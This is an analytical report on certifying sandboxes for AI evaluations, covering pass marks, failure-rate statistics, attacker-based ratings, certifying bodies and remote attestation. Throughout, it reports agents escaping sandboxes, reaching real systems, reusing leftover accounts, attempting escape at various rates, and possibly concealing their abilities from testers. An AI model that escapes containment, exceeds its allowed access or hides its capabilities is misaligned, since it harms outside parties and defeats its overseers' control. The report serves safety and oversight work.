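Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Since its incidents, Anthropic has deployed a classifier that blocks a suspected escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Detection takes almost no time for anything the classifier recognises, but the staff's reaction time still matters for whatever it misses.

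Certifiers should time a stop until nothing remains active, whatever the shutdown controller reports. In the accident sequence for design type B, a certifier who accepted the verifier's report would have recorded five minutes, but the stop actually took 29.

Records are easiest to check if testers number every probe action and look for gaps in the log. The agent's own account doesn't count towards a record's completeness. Singh and colleagues argue that a claim needs both a description of the apparatus and a preserved record of what happened in it. The receipt that SC Media recommends for each evaluation should also identify the network policy actually in force, the targets, the model's safeguards, whether other customers shared the environment, and where the evidence is stored.

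These pass marks are illustrative:

| Criterion | Measurement | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic outside the allowlist | Probe messages that arrive by a forbidden route | None |
| Time to detection | From the failure of an inner barrier to the first effective response | 5 minutes in every trial |
| Time to a verified stop | From the order until an independent search finds nothing active | 15 minutes in every trial |
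| Completeness of records | Numbered probe actions that appear in the stored log | All of them |

The time limits apply to every trial because an average could obscure a single night when nobody answered the alarm. With these figures, the remaining barrier must hold for more than 20 minutes.

### Why "no harm occurred" is a poor criterion

A sandbox should not pass merely because it has never caused harm. The Irregular environments had an open internet connection, yet Anthropic found unauthorised access to real systems in only six of the 141,006 runs it first reviewed. At that rate, a tester who waited for harm would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing any. (The number needed may be lower, since some of the runs may not have had open access.) A probe that tried to reach one outside address would have found the open connection in seconds.

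Whether harm occurs also depends on what outsiders do. AISI reports that when an agent in the British tests sent out malicious code, a member of the public became suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment built for such code. That person's caution is not evidence that the institute's sandbox worked. Anthropic's later review of its internal evaluations found various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. All of those sandboxes would pass under a no-harm criterion.

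Harm can also take months to come to light. The Mitiga executive reports in TechRadar that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. A certifier who asked about harm during those 84 days might have got a truthful but useless answer. The American agencies' definition of a control incident, as National Law Review gives it, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on harm.

### What clean runs can show

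Suppose each run has the same probability p of a containment failure, and the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect another. The probability that n runs are all clean is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is high, a long clean series would be surprising. Statisticians usually set the limit of surprise at 5%, and the largest failure rate still compatible with the result is then the one that solves:

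(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives a convenient approximation known as the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n

After 122 clean runs, the same number as in the British tests, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 2.4% on the failure rate. If the true rate were 2.4%, a tester would still see 122 clean runs about one time in twenty. The limit isn't an estimate of the failure rate, which could be zero, and it doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 2.4%.

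To support a limit of one in a million, a tester needs about three million clean runs. Anthropic reports that each of the seven runs in its four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At ten hours each, three million runs would take about 3,400 years of agent time, or nearly three and a half years with a thousand agents working in parallel. A developer would have replaced the model long before the test finished. If the test allows one failure, the limit becomes about 4.7/n, and the number of runs needed rises to 4.7 million.

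If testers repair the sandbox after a failure, they should restart the count, because the earlier clean runs came from a different configuration. They must also allow for failures their monitors miss. If the monitors catch only half of all failures, the limit for n apparently clean runs doubles to about 6/n.

The formula works for response times too. If staff meet the five-minute limit in all of 59 independent trials, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that they would meet it at least 95% of the time. After only twelve successful drills, the tester could claim with the same confidence only that they would meet it at least about 78% of the time. Testers can run 59 trials of an automatic control in an afternoon, but unannounced drills for night staff take far longer, so certifiers will probably have to accept weaker evidence about people.

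### Applying intervals to the published counts

When some trials fail, a tester can calculate a range of plausible failure rates. The intervals below use the Clopper–Pearson method, which excludes a rate if, at that rate, the chance of seeing at least as many failures as observed, or the chance of seeing at most as many, is below 2.5%. The intervals assume for now that trials are independent.

| What was counted | Observed rate | 95% interval |
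|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | 2.1 per 100,000 | 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000 |
| Anthropic: 6 runs with unauthorised access in 141,006 | 4.3 per 100,000 | 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000 |
| AISI: 10 runs with unsanctioned actions in 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only: 9 runs in 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only: 1 run in 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |

The last two rows follow from AISI's statement that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions came from one run, which leaves nine runs with unsanctioned actions for Mythos 5. The other five models had none in 44 attempts, but by the rule of three their rate could still be as high as about 7%. The overall figure of 8.2% therefore depends on the mix of models tested, and it would have badly misled an evaluator who used only Mythos 5.

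Anthropic counted unauthorised access to real systems, while AISI counted a wider range of actions by agents that had internet access by design. Neither measured how often a closed boundary fails, so comparing their rows can't show which organisation had the better sandbox.

#### The fourth incident

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. A fair count has to add both the incident to the original three and the set's runs to the original 141,006. Anthropic does not give the size of the set. If it held 47,002 runs, the combined rate would be 4 in 188,008, which equals the old rate of 3 in 141,006. The rate would be higher if the set held fewer runs and lower if it held more.

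The disclosure does weaken the first count in another way, because it shows that the search was incomplete. A certifier should treat three as the number of incidents found rather than the total that occurred.

Anthropic's later, wider search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. This low rate can be misleading because most of those transcripts came from work that gave the model little or no opportunity to reach an outside system, so a certifier can learn almost nothing about containment from them.

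### Runs that share an environment

The calculations so far assume that runs are independent. In the British tests, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so one run made another more likely to go wrong. The interval of 4.0% to 14.6% should therefore be wider.

Shared settings create a stronger dependence between runs, even when the agents never communicate. If ten thousand runs use copies of one sandbox, each run tests the agents again, but together they count as only one test of a network rule because every copy has the same rule.

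When the claim is about how often staff build a sandbox with a dangerous fault, the right unit is the configuration. Suppose a tester examines 20 independently built configurations, finds no fault in any of them, and carries out 500 clean runs in each:

- With runs as the unit, n is 10,000 and the limit is about 0.03%.
- With configurations as the unit, n is 20 and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

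The second figure is more than 400 times the first, and it is the one that matters to an evaluator about to build a twenty-first configuration.

Real cases may fall somewhere between the two. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for data that come in clusters:

effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of runs in each configuration, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (always the same). With 10,000 runs, m = 500 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number of runs is about 196, which gives a limit of 1.5%. More runs in the same 20 configurations could never raise the effective number above 200. The correction is only approximate for rare failures, and nobody has published a value of ρ for sandboxes, so a cautious certifier would assume ρ = 1.

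To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of sandbox configurations fail, a tester needs to test about 300 and find no failures. This takes less work if software builds the sandboxes, because the tester could have it build 300 from scratch and send the same probes from each. The 300 must be a fair sample of the configurations the certificate will cover, including those that staff set up in a hurry.

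### Why no bound covers a more capable system

The probability p applies to a particular agent doing particular tasks in a particular sandbox, and it may change if the agent changes. If the agents tested lack the skill to find a hidden flaw, three million clean runs would support an upper limit on p of one in a million for those agents, but the next model might find the flaw in its first hour.

Anthropic's tests show that one model's rate of escape attempts is a poor guide to another's. In simulated programming tasks that a model could not complete without crossing clear boundaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a concrete attempt to leave its sandbox in 70% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5, 35% for Opus 4.8, 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1. Because Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave, its clean record would give a certifier very little evidence about whether the sandbox works.

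How a model is trained can matter more than its generation. Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, with deliberately easy exploits to measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs (interval roughly 26% to 52%). The two versions of Opus 4.8 might look equally dangerous on a test of hacking ability.

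Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize evaluation results much beyond the specific settings of the test. He was talking about models, but the same problem applies to sandboxes if their test results depend on which model was inside. More data from the same agents can't solve this, so the pass criterion has to state how strong an attacker the sandbox withstood.

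### Ratings that assume an attacker

Other industries have certified barriers against intelligent opponents for decades. They specify an attacker and measure how much effort a break-in takes, and they seldom ask how often the barrier fails.

Burglary-resistant safes have the plainest ratings. Under the American standard UL 687, a TL-15 safe must resist skilled attackers with hand and power tools for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe must resist a somewhat larger set of tools for 30 minutes. The TRTL-30 rating adds cutting torches, and TXTL-60 adds explosives and extends the time to an hour. The clock runs only while the attackers are working on the safe, and they may study its design beforehand. A TL-30 safe can still be opened, so its owner needs an alarm that brings somebody within half an hour, which is the same inequality as the one for sandbox response times.

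Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, grades the attacker in more detail. Its evaluation method gives points for the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, the inside knowledge required, the opportunity for access, and the equipment. The total places the attack in a band:

| Points the attack requires | Attack potential | The product can claim to resist |
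|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No rated attacker |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | High |

For example, suppose an attack takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4), with restricted design information (3), easy access (1) and standard equipment (0). The total is 14, so if this is the easiest way in, the developer can claim that the product resists attackers with enhanced-basic potential.

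AI systems change this calculation because they can reduce the time and expertise an attack requires. If a model lets a layperson carry out the same attack within a day, both of those scores fall to 0 and the total falls to 4. The evaluator could add 4 points by counting the model as specialised equipment, but the total would still be only 8, and the product would lose its rating even though it hasn't changed. A sandbox scheme could keep the idea of attack potential but would need a new scale, with points for computing budget, the number of copies and access to particular models.

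The North American programme for validating cryptographic modules, the devices and software that protect secret keys, relies more on required features. Its current standard, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. For hardware modules, Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence. Level 3 requires the module to erase its unprotected keys if somebody opens it, and Level 4 adds protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages. A module's overall level is the lowest it achieves in any graded area, much like the weakest-link rule for sandbox evidence. Accredited laboratories test a named version in a stated operating environment, and a validation normally stays active for five years.

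AI already has a scheme similar to these. TechRadar mentions RAND's five security levels for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND grades the levels by the attacker each should stop, from amateurs up to the most capable states. They cover theft from a laboratory, not what an agent can do from inside a sandbox.

#### What a sandbox rating would state

A rating for the fictional design type A might read:

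> Design type A resisted four specialists for 20 working days and AI system M for 50,000 agent-hours. The attackers had the full design documents and began with control of every virtual machine, the software library and one host computer. The rating expires after six months, or earlier if the configuration changes, somebody reports a relevant flaw, or an evaluator proposes to test a system better than M at escaping.

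The agent-hours matter because agents can work in parallel. A thousand copies use 50,000 hours in a little over two days, so a barrier that would hold one agent for years may not last a week. OpenAI's rebuilt package server lasted about a day after evaluations resumed in July. A day would have been long enough if somebody had been watching for the attempt and stopped it.

The last expiry condition is hard to apply because it requires grading a model before testing it. Anthropic's advice to its partners partly addresses this problem. Before an evaluation, the model to be tested should look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This should happen under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox.

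Testing a sandbox with the new model as the attacker gives much better evidence than an older model's record, but if the new model conceals its ability, the sandbox's rating will be too high. The test also relies on a second sandbox to contain the attacker. That sandbox was rated against weaker attackers, so an air gap is the sensible choice there. If a new model can't safely play the attacker, the certifier should let the rating lapse for that model.

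A six-month limit on a pass is a guess, but the five years allowed for a cryptographic validation would be far too long. Developers now release stronger models several times a year, and each release may make a good sandbox inadequate.

### A fixed pass mark or a safety case

A certifier could apply the same pass marks to every sandbox of a given class, or ask each owner for a safety case written for the intended use. With fixed marks, results are comparable, a small evaluator knows what to build, a customer can understand the certificate without hiring an engineer, and nobody can change the marks after seeing the result.

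Fixed pass marks encourage people to design for the test. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. A sandbox's owner could game the test less blatantly, by putting the best staff on duty in the week of the drills. A fixed mark also can't cover a danger that nobody foresaw when setting it.

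A safety case can address the specifics of one evaluation, such as why a missing cable makes most network tests unnecessary, or why a class of agent needs a stricter time limit than usual. But its owner has an incentive to believe it, which can be dangerous. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger. The people who prepared it had tended to assume that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for many years. An evaluator who relies on the clean record of earlier models could make the same mistake.

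The American guidance leaves the decision to the organisation. According to The Vanguard USA, runs should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. This makes senior leaders accountable but doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, and leaders in a hurry to release a model may be easily satisfied.

For sandboxes, it is better to use pass marks as a minimum and a safety case for what can't be counted. The marks would cover forbidden traffic, detection, stopping, records and the attacker that the sandbox resisted. In the safety case, the owner would have to argue that the hazard class suits the model, that the barriers don't share a weakness, and that the tested configurations represent the ones in use. The certifier could tighten a mark in response to a good argument, but should never accept an argument as an excuse for a failed mark. If a test is important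 enough to run in a sandbox that failed, the people responsible can approve it separately, as transport authorities do with special arrangements, but they shouldn't call the approval a certificate.

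## Who certifies, and how a certificate stays valid

A certificate for an AI sandbox is useful only if the certifier can refuse to grant it. The certifier must understand the network, have access to the records, and be independent enough to refuse a company with a model waiting to be tested. No existing body meets all three requirements, so choosing any of them means accepting a weakness in at least one area.

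### The possible certifiers

The entries in this table are judgements about the position in late 2026.

| Certifier | Independence | Access | Skill | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None when the sandbox is its own | Complete | High | Its own rules |
| A contracted evaluator | Weak, since the developer pays and can hire someone else | Whatever the contract allows | Often high | The contract |
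| An accredited private body | Better, if somebody can revoke its accreditation | By contract, or by law if a law requires certificates | Mostly still to be built up | None until a law or a buyer demands its certificate |
| A national institute | Independent of developers but not of governments | Voluntary in Britain | High | None in Britain at present |
| An international body | Potentially the greatest | Whatever its member states grant | Still to be recruited | None until states agree to it |

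Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much safety testing remains within the companies that build the models. Since August, Anthropic has also set conditions for outside testers' sandboxes, including its strict network default. Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* reports that these testers must also watch the model throughout. KultureGeek's *Anthropic reprend les tests cyber externes de Claude avec de nouveaux garde-fous* adds that they must confirm that each task can be solved.

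Anthropic is a second party to those sandboxes, because it wants the test results and will share the blame if its model escapes. This is probably the closest existing thing to containment approval, but the evaluator has no similar power over Anthropic's own sandboxes. An evaluator with several customers may also have to satisfy several sets of rules.

An evaluator working under contract may face limits on what it can publish. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), an article on a Turkish technology site, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to limit what outside evaluators could do with the information they gathered. Only weeks earlier, the two companies had joined a voluntary scheme to admit those evaluators. Some limits are reasonable, since nobody should publish the details of an unrepaired flaw. But the contract should at least protect the certifier's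 right to publish the result, because a certifier that can't announce that it refused a certificate can't warn the sandbox's next user.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most careful proposals for keeping a private body honest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between the AI industry and auditing, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the accountants who audit listed American companies. Brundage and colleagues designed these rules for audits of whole companies, but the rules would suit sandbox certifiers equally well. Finding staff may be harder, because people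 who can break out of a virtual machine already have plenty of job offers from developers.

A national institute doesn't need developers' money, but it needs their cooperation and sometimes another government's. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not be able to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to hold the models back pending an American review. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a newspaper report of 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. The institute was soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon under a voluntary agreement, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express). Britain's AI minister,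 Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

That dispute was about access to models, and a sandbox certifier can do most of its work without a model. It needs the configuration, the records, access to the duty staff and permission to attack the sandbox, which it can do with probes and human testers. It needs the model mainly when the model is to play the attacker. A national institute could therefore have certified a sandbox in September even while it couldn't test the model that was going inside.

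The UK's AI Security Institute may not want to act as a certifier. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to impose requirements on developers and hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* notes that the government has not committed to replacing the voluntary regime.

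Certification could build on an existing international network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. The document is about evaluating AI, but the same institutes could agree on a common way to test sandboxes. They could also examine one another's sandboxes, since an institute that runs dangerous evaluations shouldn't certify its own.

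### Proposals for new bodies and levels of assurance

#### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026 a group of scientists published an open letter on containment. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, 463 experts from 34 countries signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI. They made three recommendations:

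1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt high-assurance containment immediately, and should air-gap those models by default at first.
2. Governments and experts should establish an international body to standardise methods of alignment and containment that allow more outside access than an air gap does. The body should also record and track containment failures.
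3. Organisations should have to report security incidents involving containment failure to that body, and the reports should eventually become public.

Evaluators can act on the first recommendation without waiting for a new institution. Applying it to deployed models would be much more drastic, because a company can't air-gap a service that it sells over the internet. The second recommendation would produce standards to certify against, and the third would supply the failure records that sandbox designers lack. Designers couldn't calculate failure rates from those records unless the new body also collected the number of runs. None of the three recommendations gives that body the job of inspecting sandboxes, so someone else would still have to do it.

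Tamindir reports that, for models that do go online, the signatories want the model's freedom of action balanced against people's ability to predict whether its actions will cause a security breach. This is sensible but hard to make into a pass mark, because predictions of this kind failed at the UK institute.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger sandboxes and procedures could have prevented. LeCun and the signatories disagree greatly about where AI is heading, but a certifier's work would be much the same whichever side is right.

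#### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a different proposal in the summer of 2026. According to TechCentral, he modelled it on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. AI developers would fund the new body, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. If the process worked, passing it could become a condition of sale in the United States.

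The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would prefer a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with statutory power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the voluntary stage would achieve much. He points out that comparable international bodies in finance worked because members who ignored them faced real penalties.

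A review before release comes too late in a model's life to serve as a containment plan. The 2026 failures happened during training and testing, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that helped attack Hugging Face, so such a review would not have caught it. The new body would also need its own sandbox, which would hold the most capable model from each company in turn. That sandbox should be among the first to be certified, and the new body should not certify it.

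#### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence to place in an auditor's findings. The last column of the table below is only an illustration of how the levels might apply to a sandbox.

| Level | What the auditor can offer | What it might mean for a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The certifier reads configuration files that the owner supplies and runs agreed probes |
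| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the company as a whole | The certifier copies the configuration from the running machines, interviews the night staff and chooses its own probes |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage | The certifier also looks for dangerous evaluations that the owner runs outside any certified sandbox |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | The certifier would detect an owner who showed it one system and used another |

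Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

The levels measure the audit rather than the sandbox, so an auditor could establish with great confidence that a sandbox is weak. A containment certificate would therefore need two grades, one for the hazard class the sandbox can hold and one for how thoroughly the auditor checked it. Even for a Class 2 model, a Class 3 sandbox certified at AAL-1 might be riskier than a Class 2 sandbox certified at AAL-2.

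### What laws and the White House accord require

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, so an auditor who wants to inspect a sandbox depends on the company's cooperation.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which has legal force, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, according to TNW's summary. It also requires them to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing. But the cybersecurity duty is to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, which is nearly the reverse of containment. A company could make its model very hard to steal and still test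 it in a sandbox with an open connection.

The reporting duty is more useful, though it applies only after something has gone wrong. By late August no European authority had said publicly that anyone had notified it of the summer's incidents, and TNW leaves regulators to decide whether those incidents met the legal definition. The enforcement unit had about 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. It may be sufficient for punishing a developer afterwards, but the duties in Article 55 don't give a certifier a containment test to apply.

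Legislators also rely on companies' own safety frameworks, which explain how the companies will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

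Containment is part of the risk treatment score, which had a median of 21%. A company that copied its rivals' best commitment on every point would have scored 54%. Scores for independent checks were also low, with seven of the twelve companies getting zero for the involvement of internal auditors. In this study, "containment measures" means information security that stops people from stealing a model and the model from copying itself out. That overlaps with sandbox containment but leaves out most of what went wrong in 2026, when agents caused trouble without copying out their own weights.

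Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised, which may differ from what they do. They also found that some companies weakened their promises over time without clear justification, so the December 2025 scores may not describe the frameworks a year later. Anthropic, for example, introduced its containment rules for outside testers eight months after the scoring.

A promise in a framework has one advantage over a rule for partners: California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. It is unclear what counts as a violation, but a precise containment claim in the framework would make one easier to recognise. That gives regulators a good reason to ask for such a claim, though a company's lawyers may advise against it for the same reason.

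### What ends a certificate

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. A containment claim already lists its conditions, so a certifier can use them to identify most of the events that should interrupt a certificate.

| Event | What it puts in doubt | Suggested consequence |
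|---|---|---|
| A new model | Its hazard class, and whether it is a better attacker than the testers were | The certificate doesn't cover that model until somebody grades it |
| A new tool, credential or network rule | The configuration | Suspension until testers repeat every scenario the change could affect |
| A newly reported flaw in a component | The attack the claim assumes | Suspension if the flaw gives agents more than the claim allowed for |
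| A near-miss | Whether the barriers fail independently | A review, then the same fault again with the surviving barrier removed |
| A containment failure | The whole claim | Withdrawal, repair and a full retest |
| New duty staff or working hours | The times to detect and to stop | Fresh unannounced drills |
| The expiry date | Anything that changed without a record | A full retest |

Certifiers should suspend a certificate when the owner has reported a change that still needs testing, and withdraw it when the certified claim turns out to be false. Suspension should be treated as ordinary maintenance. If certifiers treated it like withdrawal, owners would have a reason not to report changes.

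Applying the third row takes some thought. The sample claim for design type A assumes that agents control only one of the host computers. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw that lets a program escape from its virtual machine to the host. The claim allows for the loss of one host, but every host runs the same software, so an agent that can escape to one can escape to all of them. The certificate has to be suspended until the owner repairs the flaw or testers show that containment holds even if agents control every host.

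If the second test succeeds, the certifier can rewrite the claim to assume that agents control all the hosts, so the next flaw of this kind won't interrupt the claim's validity. The stronger assumption takes more work to test at the start but saves work later.

Some changes should need no new test, just as drums that differ only in their surface treatment need none. For example, an owner might add a practice target inside the closed network or replace a broken disk with an identical one. The certifier has to list these exceptions beforehand, because a certificate that lapsed at every change would not stay valid for long.

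The table is also useful only if somebody notices the event. Anthropic requires outside testers to check their sandbox before every evaluation, which helps catch accidental changes that nobody thought to report.

### Notice to past customers

When a certifier finds a fault, withdrawing the certificate protects only future users. The fault may have been there for months, so earlier users need to know whether their runs were exposed to it.

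SC Media points out that a typical contract requires the evaluator to notify a customer only about incidents in that customer's own test. If the evaluator finds an open network route during another customer's test, it may have no duty to tell anyone who used the same route before. The article recommends a clause requiring notice of any material defect in infrastructure that the customer's runs passed through. The notice would list the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity, and the evidence still missing. A customer could also ask the supplier to check which of the customer's old runs used the faulty configuration.

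Good records make this a simple search. Suppose a supplier has carried out 12,000 runs for three laboratories. It opened a route by mistake in build 41 of its sandbox and closed it in build 44. Its records show that builds 41 to 43 handled 1,900 runs for the first laboratory, 600 for the second and none for the third. The first two then have 2,500 transcripts to examine between them, and the third has none. If the supplier hadn't recorded build numbers, the three laboratories would have to search all 12,000. SC Media warns that by then the logs may have been deleted, or someone may have changed a configuration without recording which jobs used it.

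A certifier could make the search easier by keeping its own copy of each certified configuration's digest. It would also know who else uses the design, which a single customer usually doesn't. The contract still doesn't cover the people most likely to be hurt, such as the owner of an attacked website, because they aren't customers. A certificate should require the sandbox's owner to search for any outsiders the affected runs reached and notify them too.

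### Remote attestation

All of these records come from the owner, who may be mistaken about what is running. Remote attestation lets the machine's hardware supply some of the evidence. *Attestable Audits* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describe versions of the same procedure, which works roughly like this:

1. When the machine starts, it computes digests of its firmware and of the software image it has loaded.
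2. A secure chip signs them with a private key that nobody can extract. NVIDIA builds this key into the chip during manufacture.
3. A verifier on another machine compares the signed digests with a list of approved versions.
4. If they match, the verifier releases whatever secrets the machine needs, such as the key that decrypts a model.

The last step could give a certificate some force without a law. A developer could encrypt a model so that it ran only in a certified configuration. If somebody later found a flaw in that configuration, the verifier could remove it from the list, and a machine that started up with it would not get the decryption key. *Attestable Audits* gives the ability to revoke an image after a vulnerability is discovered as a reason for including the software image in what the chip signs.

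In August 2026, Google DeepMind tried the technique on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. It ran the model in enclaves, sealed parts of a computer whose contents even the operator can't read. Two outside organisations tested the model. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. Google DeepMind (2026) called this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of its class.

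OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test in which the testers never saw the model's weights and Google DeepMind never saw the questions or the answers. Each side used PySyft to submit its confidential code, approve the other's and run the test. The aim was to stop test questions from leaking into the training of later models.

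The pilot shows that a developer and an evaluator can agree on exactly what will run without revealing their secrets to each other, which removes a common excuse for refusing an outside check. It didn't test containment, and parts of its method work against it. An enclave is designed to keep the computer's owner out, which is a different job from keeping a program in, as a sandbox must. Hiding the answers from Google DeepMind was harmless when the model was answering questions. If the model had been an agent attacking a network, only the evaluator could have watched it, and the developer's staff couldn't have seen what they might have to stop.

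Attestation is also limited in time and scope. NVIDIA describes it as typically a single check at start-up, but some runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted more than 30 hours. The signed digests cover the software on one machine, not the network outside it. Irregular's sandboxes could have matched an approved image exactly while the connection beyond them was open. A certifier should therefore want the gateway to attest its own rules too, repeatedly during the run.

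Someone also has to vouch for the machines. The pilot ran on Google Cloud, so the company whose model was being tested and the hardware supplier belonged to the same group. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026), a product announcement, describes a service developed with Google Cloud in which the security company DigiCert independently verifies that systems hosted there are genuine and unaltered. A sandbox scheme would need something similar.

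### How the UK institute returned to testing

The return to cyber testing by the UK's AISI shows how an organisation can requalify its own sandbox when nobody offers a certificate. After agents acted against real people in July 2026, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three changes it would make before resuming them. On 1 October it announced that it had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluation work that week. Several AISI teams worked on the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

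The changes correspond fairly well to the faults. The last column gives evidence that an outside certifier could have asked for.

| Fault in July | Change before resuming | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could reach the whole internet | Tighter controls on internet access | Probe messages to forbidden addresses, none of which arrive |
| Nobody watched the runs as they happened | Real-time monitoring | The time from a staged misuse to a verified stop, including at night |
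| The task left its limits unclear | A reassessment of how staff design evaluations and their environments | A working solution for each task and a reason for each outside connection |

The institute got several things right. It set its conditions before it started the repairs, which makes it harder to declare success too early. It published those conditions, told other organisations what it had learned, and resumed only part of its work while describing the rest as unfinished. It also rightly examined how its staff make decisions about risk, because the open connection had been deliberate.

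But the institute also judged whether it had met its own conditions. The National Cyber Security Centre brought expertise, but it wasn't a third party, because it is part of the same government and had helped with the repairs. The institute was also under pressure to hurry. While the tests were paused, reports appeared that American developers might withhold their new models, and an institute that can't test is in a poor position to ask for access. None of this shows that the institute resumed too early, but outsiders have little besides its word to go on, and it had been wrong about the same sandbox in July.

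Anthropic resumed its evaluations sooner, but the same difficulty arises. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, the company paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them by 31 August, with its new classifier in place. KultureGeek reports Anthropic's claim that the classifier would have caught the earlier incidents, but notes that independent tests have not yet measured what it misses. A certifier would have wanted to test the classifier on some attacks its designers hadn't seen.

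### One supplier serving many laboratories

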